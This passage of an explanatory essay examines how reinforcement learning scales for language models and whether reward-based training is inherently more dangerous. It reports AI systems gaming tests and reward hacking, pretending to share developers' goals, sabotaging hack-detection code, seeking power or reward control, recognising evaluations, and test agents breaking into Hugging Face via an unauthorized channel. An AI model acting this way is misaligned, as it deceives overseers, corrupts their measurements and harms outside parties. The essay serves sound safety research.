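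"How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency" likewise concludes that RL can succeed when the target behavior is a few bits away from what the model already does, but can't teach a language from scratch. The essay also suggests that older game-playing systems gained little from larger networks because they received too few bits to fill those networks.

### What the scaling studies found

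For pretraining, researchers have long been able to predict how much a given increase in compute will reduce the loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to do the same for RL, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (an hour of work by one AI chip). They fitted this curve to the share of math problems a model solved:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

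Here C is the RL compute used so far, R0 is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that training approaches. Cmid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 61%, and B is 2. The model reaches 45.5% at Cmid. Doubling the compute adds 9.3 percentage points, doubling it again adds 4.4, and a third doubling adds 1.3.

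In their longest training run of an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They also found that different RL methods approach different ceilings. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Many other changes mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These results support Epoch AI's objection that the slope in OpenAI's early charts was not a fixed property of RL.

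A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much RL compute. This is consistent with the idea that better pretraining leaves a model less to learn through RL, although the two models also differed in design. Later work is also consistent with this. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a study of Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in which the larger ones learned more from each RL sample. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, among models of the same size trained on chess, those with more pretraining consistently did better after SFT and so began RL at a higher level. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for RL also grows with compute, following a power law.

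Khatri and colleagues measured success on problems held out from the training set, which is easier to predict than success in a different field. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained for 150 more. The curves predicted math scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. When the training data were all math, scores kept rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, as in Ord's charts, but progress leveled off when the data also included code. A straight line and an S-shaped curve look nearly the same over a short range, so early results often can't show how close scores are to their ceiling.

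### How much training compute now goes to RL

DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Judging by a chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025, the model's RL compute roughly equaled its pretraining compute.

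According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for RL on its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. The post presents this as the norm at leading companies, but one coding model is not enough to establish that, and the K2 team reports that pretraining still took most of its compute. The largest developers rarely publish these figures.

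SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. If so, RL has contributed far more than we would expect from its share of the bits. But that later training started from a model that had already learned to predict an enormous amount of text.

### Fields where nobody can check the answer quickly

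All the scaling results above come from tasks that a program can score in seconds or minutes, but many new domains don't allow such quick scoring. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts were a medical treatment that took six months to evaluate, running 1,000 trials at a time would take about 2,650 years. Running more trials at once would help only up to a point, because DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times in sequence, and each set of attempts came from the newly updated model. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model learning to run month-long projects would get only one bit a month.

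Slow feedback is often noisy as well. A good treatment can fail in a small trial by chance. If half of all treatments work and a trial gives the wrong result 30% of the time, each result provides only about 0.12 bits of information, instead of the 1 bit from an error-free trial.

One way to get more feedback is to train a model to judge answers, as in RLHF. A judge can score an essay or a research plan in seconds, but its mistakes become part of the reward, a hazard the next section discusses. Another way is dense feedback, which scores the steps of an attempt as well as its result. It worked far better than an all-or-nothing reward in Clay and colleagues' experiment with a competition math problem. Ord doubts that even a finely graded score would give a model more than a few useful bits per attempt. Extra feedback also takes compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats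 reward quality as something developers can use compute to improve, since rewards for the final outcome need little compute but are weak, while models that score intermediate reasoning provide more guidance but have to run during training.

Developers also build environments, which are simulated workplaces or software systems where a program can check the result. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. In an uncharted field, developers can build environments only for the part they understand well enough to simulate.

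A system could also learn more from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit, but a failed drug trial also produces thousands of measurements. The usual RL methods for language models do not train the model to predict such observations. Learning to predict them would give a system far more information from the same trial, and is close to how Sutton wants agents to learn.

The easiest solution would be to train on checkable problems and hope the gains carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests of other subjects, one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance in every subject. SFT on worked math solutions usually did worse than RL and lowered Gemma's scores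 on everything outside mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which RL changes how often a model chooses each reasoning strategy. Training on mathematics then helps with another subject if both need the same strategies, and hurts if it suppresses a strategy the other subject needs. For example, a habit of reasoning from first principles might help with physics but not with questions that require recalling a particular fact.

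Those tests still had known answers, so they measure transfer between subjects but not to fields without a checker. Evidence about open-ended work is thinner. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* found that RL on math and code carried over poorly to tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Training models to reason before answering ordinary requests, with a model of human preferences scoring the answers, raised scores on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 7 points over standard RLHF. But other language models grade those benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that such graders score highly. Testing whether the same training improves a research plan would require carrying out the research.

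## Why might reward-based learning be inherently more dangerous?

When nobody can check an answer quickly, developers have to reward something easier to measure, such as a judge's opinion of the answer. Many worries about RL begin with the gap between that measurement and what people want. The case that RL is inherently dangerous, and not just easy to get wrong, rests on four premises:

- RL reinforces whatever scores well, including deception.
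- Reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a capable agent may act to control it.
- Long-term goals favor gaining power.
- A search for high scores finds strategies that people can't follow.

Critics dispute all four, and some of them doubt that prediction is any safer.

### Reinforcing deception

An RL algorithm doesn't distinguish between solving a problem and fooling the person who assigns the score.

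Suppose a model has to report on an experiment that failed, and a judge who can't see the data scores the reports. Of eight reports, four admit the failure and four claim success. The judge gives a reward of 1 to three of the false reports and one of the honest ones, and 0 to the rest. Training weights each report by its reward minus the average reward of 0.5, so the false reports get a combined weight of 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5, or +1, and the honest ones get −1. This makes the model more likely to lie, although nobody intended that.

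In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), Nadav Brandes argues that pure language modeling lacks this pressure. Training a model only to write as people do gives it little push to exceed human ability. It also doesn't encourage strategic lying, because it never rewards planning ahead, and people can read any reasoning the model writes out. Open-ended RL does reward planning. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model could also learn to write steps that look logical but carry hidden information. Brandes accepts RLHF that makes a model more helpful, as long as it doesn't greatly increase what the model can do.

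In the example, the scoring is at fault. If the judge had approved three honest reports and one false one, the same update would have made the model more honest. Fine-tuning on the four reports the judge actually approved would also have taught the model to lie, since three of them are false.

But RL can make a rare lie common, which plain prediction does not do. Next-token training tends to match the frequencies in its data, so a lie that follows a certain prompt in 1% of texts stays near 1%. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, RL raised a correct answer from 1% to 60%. It would have raised a convincing lie just as much if the lie had earned the same reward.

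### Controlling the reward

An agent can also interfere with the scoring itself, which researchers call reward tampering. It might change the rule that computes the reward or give that rule false information. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to do this even if its developers were careful about what they rewarded.

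In an article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's whole history is then consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. To find out which, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

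The agent loses almost no reward by running the test. Suppose the box shows 0.6. The agent still gets 0.6 if the reward depends on the number on the box, but gets 1 if it depends on the number the camera sees. Because the camera supplies the reward, the agent gets 1, and from then on the agent plans to control what the camera sees. People may intend a large reward to mean that something in the world pleased them. But the agent can always conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this.

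The danger comes from the agent trying to control the camera forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) likewise write that RL gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power so that it can intervene in its own reward.

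This argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be able to affect its own feedback and defeat people who try to stop it. It must also plan rationally over a long period and not start with firm beliefs that rule out the camera hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter find these assumptions plausible, but developers might be able to break some of them. For example, an agent that plans only a few minutes ahead has little reason to build a fortress around its camera. And an agent that judges every future by its current reward function has no reason to rewrite that function, because the new one would lead it to do things that the current one scores badly.

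### Does a trained system pursue reward?

Cohen's agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that RL does not generally produce such agents because "reward is not the optimization target." In his account, reward changes the network's weights during training, but the trained system does not necessarily try to obtain it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processes in the robot's network that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and moving the arm toward the can. Later, the robot learns what the button does. Because training has never strengthened a tendency to press buttons, Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer puts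 trash away.

Turner argues that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favors seeking the goal or seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but that is not most people's main aim in life.

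Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner considers them irrelevant here because they assume that the system tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

His argument was about model-free policy gradient methods. It is much weaker for a system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward each time it acts, because such a system is designed to pursue reward. Critics add that developers design RL algorithms to maximize reward. If a perfectly trained system would be dangerous, they see no reason to expect flaws in training to make it safe but leave it capable.

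Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had argued that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have learned what reward was. But a language model learns about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, from text before RL begins. RL could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still expects that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously.

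Even if he is right, other dangers remain. A model can reward hack without caring about reward, for example by copying a test's expected outputs into its code to pass it. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose conversations with Turner shaped the argument, pointed out that the trash robot might also take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its goals, which would be a way of gaining power rather than seeking reward.

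The distinction between what shapes a system and what it pursues is also harder to rely on if the system never stops learning. After its release, a model with a training cutoff acts but is no longer trained. *Two notions of a goal* explains that a continual learner acts while it is still being trained. Its choices can then affect the rewards that shape its later choices.

### Why long-term goals favor power

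Turner also led the best-known mathematical work on power-seeking. Suppose an agent tries to maximize its long-run average reward and can end up in one of four states and stay there: switched off, or in one of three rooms. Any four different reward values can be assigned to these states in 24 orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so the best policy accepts shutdown in those 6 and avoids it in the other 18. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be best in one order in a thousand.

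Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose one choice can lead to a copy of every long-run outcome that another choice can lead to, plus some extra outcomes. Then, for any initial rewards, at least half of the relevant ways of rearranging them favor the choice with more outcomes.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it roughly as the best reward the agent can get, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has a power of 3/4.

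In Pac-Man, the game ends in a single final state if a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score. This depends on the time horizon, because an agent that considers only its next reward has no general reason to prefer choices that leave more options open later.

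In these theorems, "most" means most ways of rearranging rewards among states, but developers don't pick an arrangement at random. They could, for example, give the highest reward to shutting down on command. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and trained policies for complicated tasks are rarely optimal.

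The theorems also don't show that an agent would take power away from people, which goes far beyond keeping the option of entering another room. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why this would happen. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to many recent theorems of this kind. He concludes that they don't establish that agents with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity, as the argument for an AI catastrophe requires.

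The theorems also don't depend on how an agent learned its policy. A planner given a long-term goal as a picture or a sentence could have the same incentives, even if it was never trained with reward. The theorems are therefore evidence that RL is more dangerous than other methods only if RL is more likely to produce systems that pursue long-term goals.

### Strategies that people can't follow

In the earlier example of the two robots, developers know roughly how the one that copies a person's walk will move, but they know very little about how the other will cross the field.

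Reward also led AlphaGo Zero away from the moves human professionals choose, but Go players can study a strange move after the game. If an AI system proposes an unfamiliar plan for a power grid, people may have to decide whether to allow it before they understand it.

But both robots can learn through RL, so the danger here comes from the freedom the reward leaves, not from RL itself. Pope thinks RL and supervised updates differ only in degree, and the formulas compared earlier partly support him.

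Pope is also optimistic about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In October 2023, he told Shapira in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* that RLHF and the imitation of human demonstrations had probably solved it some years before, though he acknowledged that unknowns could prove him wrong. The leading example then was GPT-4. OpenAI released o1, its first model with extensive RL for reasoning, the following year.

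The difference between supervised learning and RL may be one of degree, but it can still matter a great deal. Someone can inspect supervised learning examples before training begins, whereas in RL the model generates its own examples, sometimes millions of them, and people can't read them all.

Practical limits constrain RL's search for high-scoring policies. A computer that could test every possible policy and keep the highest-scoring one would be very dangerous, but nobody can build one. RL needs early successes to learn from, so when the reward comes only at the end of a long task, it depends on pretraining or some other source of structure. It starts from behavior that people have already shaped and usually stays fairly close to it.

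This protection may weaken as pretraining improves. A stronger base model will sometimes succeed at longer and harder tasks, so developers can reward more distant results and specify less about how to reach them. The shortcuts that RL produced in the string-rewriting experiment were easy for people to check, but shortcuts in a field nobody understands might not be.

### Is prediction innocent?

A model that predicts human writing has to predict the writing of liars and manipulators too. If a prompt looks like the beginning of a scam, the most accurate continuation is the rest of the scam. And if people are usually wrong or dishonest about a topic, a good predictor will write as they do, even if it has the information to do better.

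*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a capable predictor, prompted to continue a research paper dated many years from now, might treat an advanced AI system as the probable author. The predictor would then imitate that system, including any attempt to mislead the reader.

Imitation can also teach the planning that Brandes attributes to RL. Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict a demonstrator's actions, and it learned to run experiments and use the results to reach a goal. Models trained by imitation can surpass their human demonstrators, as the chess models did.

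Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it predicts survival, the bank survives 90% of the time. Predicting failure is more accurate, so a developer who tries out many versions of the system on the public and keeps the most accurate will end up with one that causes bank failures. Training on old records doesn't create this pressure, because a forecast can't affect what has already happened.

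### From safe oracles to a dilemma

In 2019, Byrnes hoped that this property of old records could make advanced AI safe. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he imagined a system that reached general intelligence through self-supervised learning alone, and proposed using it only as an oracle, which answers questions and takes no other actions. Developers would follow several rules:

- They would fix the training data and their order in advance, and freeze the model after training.
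- They would not let the model ask for more data or run other software.
- They would ask about imaginary situations, such as how someone might design a better solar cell if advanced AI did not exist, so that the answer couldn't be a self-fulfilling prophecy.
- They would obtain answers through the prediction task the model had learned, not through a new interface.

Byrnes considered whether a self-supervised system could manipulate people into giving it files full of zeros, which are easy to predict. He replied that after a bad prediction, gradient descent changes the weights in a way that would have improved that prediction. With fixed data, it never favors a plan to get easier data later. If such a plan appeared by chance, further training would be just as likely to discard it.

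A commenter objected that hard questions require search. A model trained on medical textbooks will repeat what people have written about curing Alzheimer's disease, which doesn't include a cure. To find one, it would have to search through a great many possibilities, and it might find an answer that fits the question but has terrible effects. Byrnes agreed that capable predictors would search, but thought people could use them safely by asking follow-up questions about how a treatment worked and how it would affect people's lives, provided the system wasn't trying to manipulate them.

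He later added notes to the essay saying he was less confident in his argument about manipulation and no longer excited about the approach.

Byrnes came to think that a purely self-supervised model would be safer than the AI he expects researchers to build, which would learn partly through RL, as he thinks the brain does. But he doubts that a purely self-supervised model would have general intelligence, partly because he thinks a system needs RL to choose its thoughts as well as its actions. For example, a mathematician working on an open problem has to decide which idea to pursue next, and learns from experience which kinds of ideas are worth the time.

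He also considered how he might be wrong. If a self-supervised system did reach general intelligence, he would expect it to have acquired agency, meaning that it pursued goals through its actions. Programmers might have built RL into it, or agency might have emerged because the model was simulating people, who have goals. Either way, it would be closer to the systems he fears, and he would no longer be confident that it was safer.

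Byrnes's argument links what RL adds to whether it is dangerous. He argues that a system that tries out ideas, keeps what works and builds on it can go beyond what people know, and nobody can inspect its conclusions before it reaches them. A frozen imitator stays close to what people already do, which makes it easier to trust but also makes Byrnes doubt that it could found a new science. Evidence that prediction is more capable than he thinks would therefore make reward seem less necessary, but it would also weaken his reason for thinking that predictors are safe.

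### Bengio's objection to both methods

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, does not consider imitation a safe alternative. He and his colleagues argued in 2025 that both imitation and reward maximization can produce unintended agency. A system that maximizes reward has an incentive to preserve itself and gain control, and the gap between its reward and what people intended grows more harmful as the system becomes more capable. A system that imitates people can acquire their goals, including self-preservation, and their ability to deceive, and it might eventually exceed human abilities. Bengio therefore proposes building a system that explains the world without pursuing goals.

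Turner accuses Bengio of assuming that RL produces reward maximizers by definition. They may partly be addressing different questions. Training searches for a policy that gets a high reward, but that policy doesn't have to seek reward itself. Bengio's concern about imitation applies either way, since a model could learn self-preservation from human examples alone.

### What would "inherently" have to mean?

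Using reward does not by itself make a system dangerous. For example, with the token-guessing reward described earlier, RL makes the same average update as ordinary next-token training.

A more modest claim is that, at the same level of ability, RL makes dangerous behavior more likely than other methods do. This is plausible for long, open-ended tasks, because RL can make rare behavior common and rewarding a result doesn't specify how to achieve it. But better scoring might reduce the difference, and a risk that depends on the quality of the scoring is serious but not inherent to RL. Only a comparison between equally capable systems could establish how large the difference is.

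Reward-based learning would be inherently more dangerous only if the danger remained however well developers designed the reward. This would mean that any reward capable of teaching a system a new domain also left room for deception, tampering or seizing power, and that training produced systems that took advantage of it. Another method would also have to produce the same abilities without the same danger. If mastering a new domain always requires pursuing distant goals by untested means, the danger comes from the ability itself, and training without reward would not remove it.

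## What do experiments and incidents show about the danger?

An incident can show that a model trained with RL did something harmful. To show that RL caused the harm, an experiment can compare the model with a copy that lacked that training. No published study appears to have compared equally capable systems trained with and without RL, but several have tested possible causes of harmful behavior.

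### Cheating that spread

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The team told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents that resembled ordinary web pages. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production runs where those tricks would work.

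The model learned to cheat, as the team expected, but it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code about 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that it continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through software tools.

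In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models: two versions of OLMo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three tricks. They also trained control models using the same RL with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of learning to cheat from that of RL in general.

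When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. The OLMo models also learned to cheat when only the documents described the tricks, but the GPT-OSS models didn't. Wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In the worst of the runs that relied on documents alone, the model misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time when given the chance. Its average on the other five tests was 2.4%.

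The larger OLMo model behaved significantly worse than its control. The smaller model's result was less clear, partly because its control had also drifted slightly toward misbehavior. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehavior before any RL, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but behaved better on the six tests than before.

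The two studies are good evidence that RL can cause broad misbehavior when it rewards cheating, but the replication suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the text it has been given.

### Why permission reduced the spread

MacDiarmid's team found that preventing the cheating or making the safety training more varied could reduce the wider misbehavior. Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

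A likely explanation is that a model learns what kind of character it is playing as well as what to do. Suppose a model writes as a conscientious assistant 99% of the time and as a saboteur 1% of the time. When the prompt forbids cheating, the assistant cheats in 1% of its attempts and the saboteur in 50%. About a third of the cheating then comes from the saboteur, so rewarding cheating makes the model more like a saboteur in other tasks too. If the prompt instead allows cheating and the assistant also cheats 50% of the time, only 1% of the cheating comes from the saboteur, so rewarding it teaches the model to cheat without changing its character.

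*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* also interprets the inoculation result as a sign that the model is inferring a role. Another Anthropic result supports this account. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the wider misbehavior disappeared when the team used pretraining-style documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad behavior. If the account is right, RL provided the pressure to cheat, but associations from earlier text determined what other misbehavior came with the cheating.

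In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) tested what happens without any such documents. They used RL to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and the larger version of GPT-OSS, on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes that the models had to find themselves. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. But their scores stayed near zero on Anthropic's six tests, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

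Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the opposite of inoculation. Partway through training, they added a prompt saying that cheating was unacceptable and a clear sign of a misaligned model. If models infer their character from what they do, cheating despite this warning should have made the wider misbehavior worse. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but the six scores hardly changed. The models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

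The synthetic documents may have taught Anthropic's model to think of reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a bad character, which could explain why its result was different. Yudelson and Ivanov also say that their training may have been too weak, or too limited to software tasks. A commenter on their study reports knowing of several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way, all of which failed. Reward hacking itself can also be hard to teach. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned it very slowly through RL, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for loopholes.

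### The same harm without reward

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in a model they had trained by imitation. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention the flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of unrelated questions. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who led the research group, shows answers that call for AI supremacy, give dangerous advice, or express admiration for the Nazis.

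One comparison model learned from the same kind of insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. That model stayed almost entirely aligned. As with inoculation prompting, the bad behavior spread much less when the request made it legitimate, so the mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to RL.

Mia Taylor and colleagues came closer to Anthropic's experiment by using SFT on examples of reward hacking. The examples were mostly harmless, such as a poem that exploits a flaw in a judge's scoring method. The models learned to cheat on unfamiliar tasks, including more serious ones, and some also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship. But in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model that learned reward hacks through SFT scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment.

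Training can make a model's character worse without reward, since the training that caused the change in GPT-4o used none. These results don't cover models that have never received reward, because developers had already trained GPT-4o with human feedback.

Pretraining text can also affect how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that differed in how it described AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

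Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining text and compared the resulting models, so they can attribute the change to pretraining. Their result contradicts the view that prediction produces a neutral model which reward then corrupts, but it doesn't show that a predictor would be as dangerous as a system trained heavily with RL. Most of the experiments on SFT and pretraining measured answers to questions, and giving an alarming answer takes much less skill and persistence than carrying out a long plan.

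### RL and SFT from the same starting model

A fair test of RL against imitation would start with two copies of the same model, train one with each method until both do the same task equally well, and then compare how they behave. A few studies meet some of these conditions.

Yudelson and Ivanov also used SFT to train their two models on examples like Betley's. Both became misaligned, though they had stayed well behaved after RL. However, the SFT examples contained insecure code, while the RL tasks rewarded cheating on tests, so the training material may explain the difference just as well as the method does.

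"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports emergent misalignment from both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's researchers used SFT on GPT-4o and RL on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with about 6,000 examples or prompts for each. In the RL runs, a grader model gave higher scores to insecure code or inaccurate advice. When the graders rewarded good answers instead, the trained models never showed misalignment, which suggests that the misalignment came from what was rewarded, not from using reward itself. The study can't show which method is more dangerous, because the two methods started from different models.

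Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, provide the closest comparison. They gave models harmful requests before and after further training, mostly in mathematics, and used other AI models to judge the answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most harmful, the average rating rose by 0.83 after SFT and hardly changed after RLVR. Most of the RLVR models had different starting points from the SFT models, but three models, one trained with RLVR and two with SFT, began as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the largest test, with 1,000 harmful requests, the results were:

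| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | 9.9% |
| After RLVR | 15.7% |
| After SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| After SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% |

RLVR did some damage here, though much less than SFT, and that damage doesn't show up in the average over all the models. On the four smaller tests, the rate of harmful answers after RLVR stayed within about three percentage points of the starting model's rate.

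The training data also differed. The RLVR model was trained on its own answers to math problems, while the SFT models were trained to imitate long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. The SFT models may have learned R1's tendency to answer harmful requests along with its mathematics. Cho and colleagues also did not ensure that the models they compared had equal mathematical ability.

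They also give a theoretical reason for the result, using the earlier formula for RL with a KL penalty and treating the success rate of each line of reasoning as its reward. If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning succeed equally often, RL multiplies the probability of both by the same amount, so the model remains as safe as it was. That assumption is reasonable for math problems, but it fails when cheating succeeds more often than honest work. Suppose a model works honestly 90% of the time and cheats 10%, honest work succeeds half the time, cheating always succeeds, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the weight of honest work by about 12 and the weight of cheating by about 148, so the honest share falls from 90% to about 42%.

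The theory therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests: RL with a sound checker may disturb a model's existing safety less than SFT does. This agrees with the earlier finding that RL keeps a model closer to its original policy and causes less forgetting. If the checker has loopholes, the same formula predicts that RL will make the model worse.

RL can also teach safe behavior directly. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared RL with SFT for training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. SFT's gains depended on the base model and were negligible for one, whereas RL gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. In comparisons on similar models, then, RL has often looked safer than SFT. But those studies mostly measured responses to harmful requests or general questions, not conduct on the long tasks that worry critics of RL.

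### Models that recognize tests

All these measurements could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during one RL run.

This comparison of one model before and after training links the change to that training run, but it doesn't show that reward itself was the cause. Any improvement in reasoning might make a model recognize tests more often, and so could pretraining text about AI evaluations. Recognizing tests makes good behavior in them less reassuring, though it isn't itself misconduct.

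Training against visible misconduct might make the problem worse by teaching a model to hide its misconduct. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found the model's fairly open misbehavior partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect something more serious. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

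### Cheating that changed a measurement

METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task prohibits.

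The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

With the cheating attempts excluded, the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

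OpenAI trains its reasoning models with RL, but the evaluation does not show that RL caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. Researchers who want to compare RL with other methods at equal capability will also find it hard to tell whether two models are equally capable if the same model's measured ability can vary more than twentyfold depending on how evaluators treat cheating.

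OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

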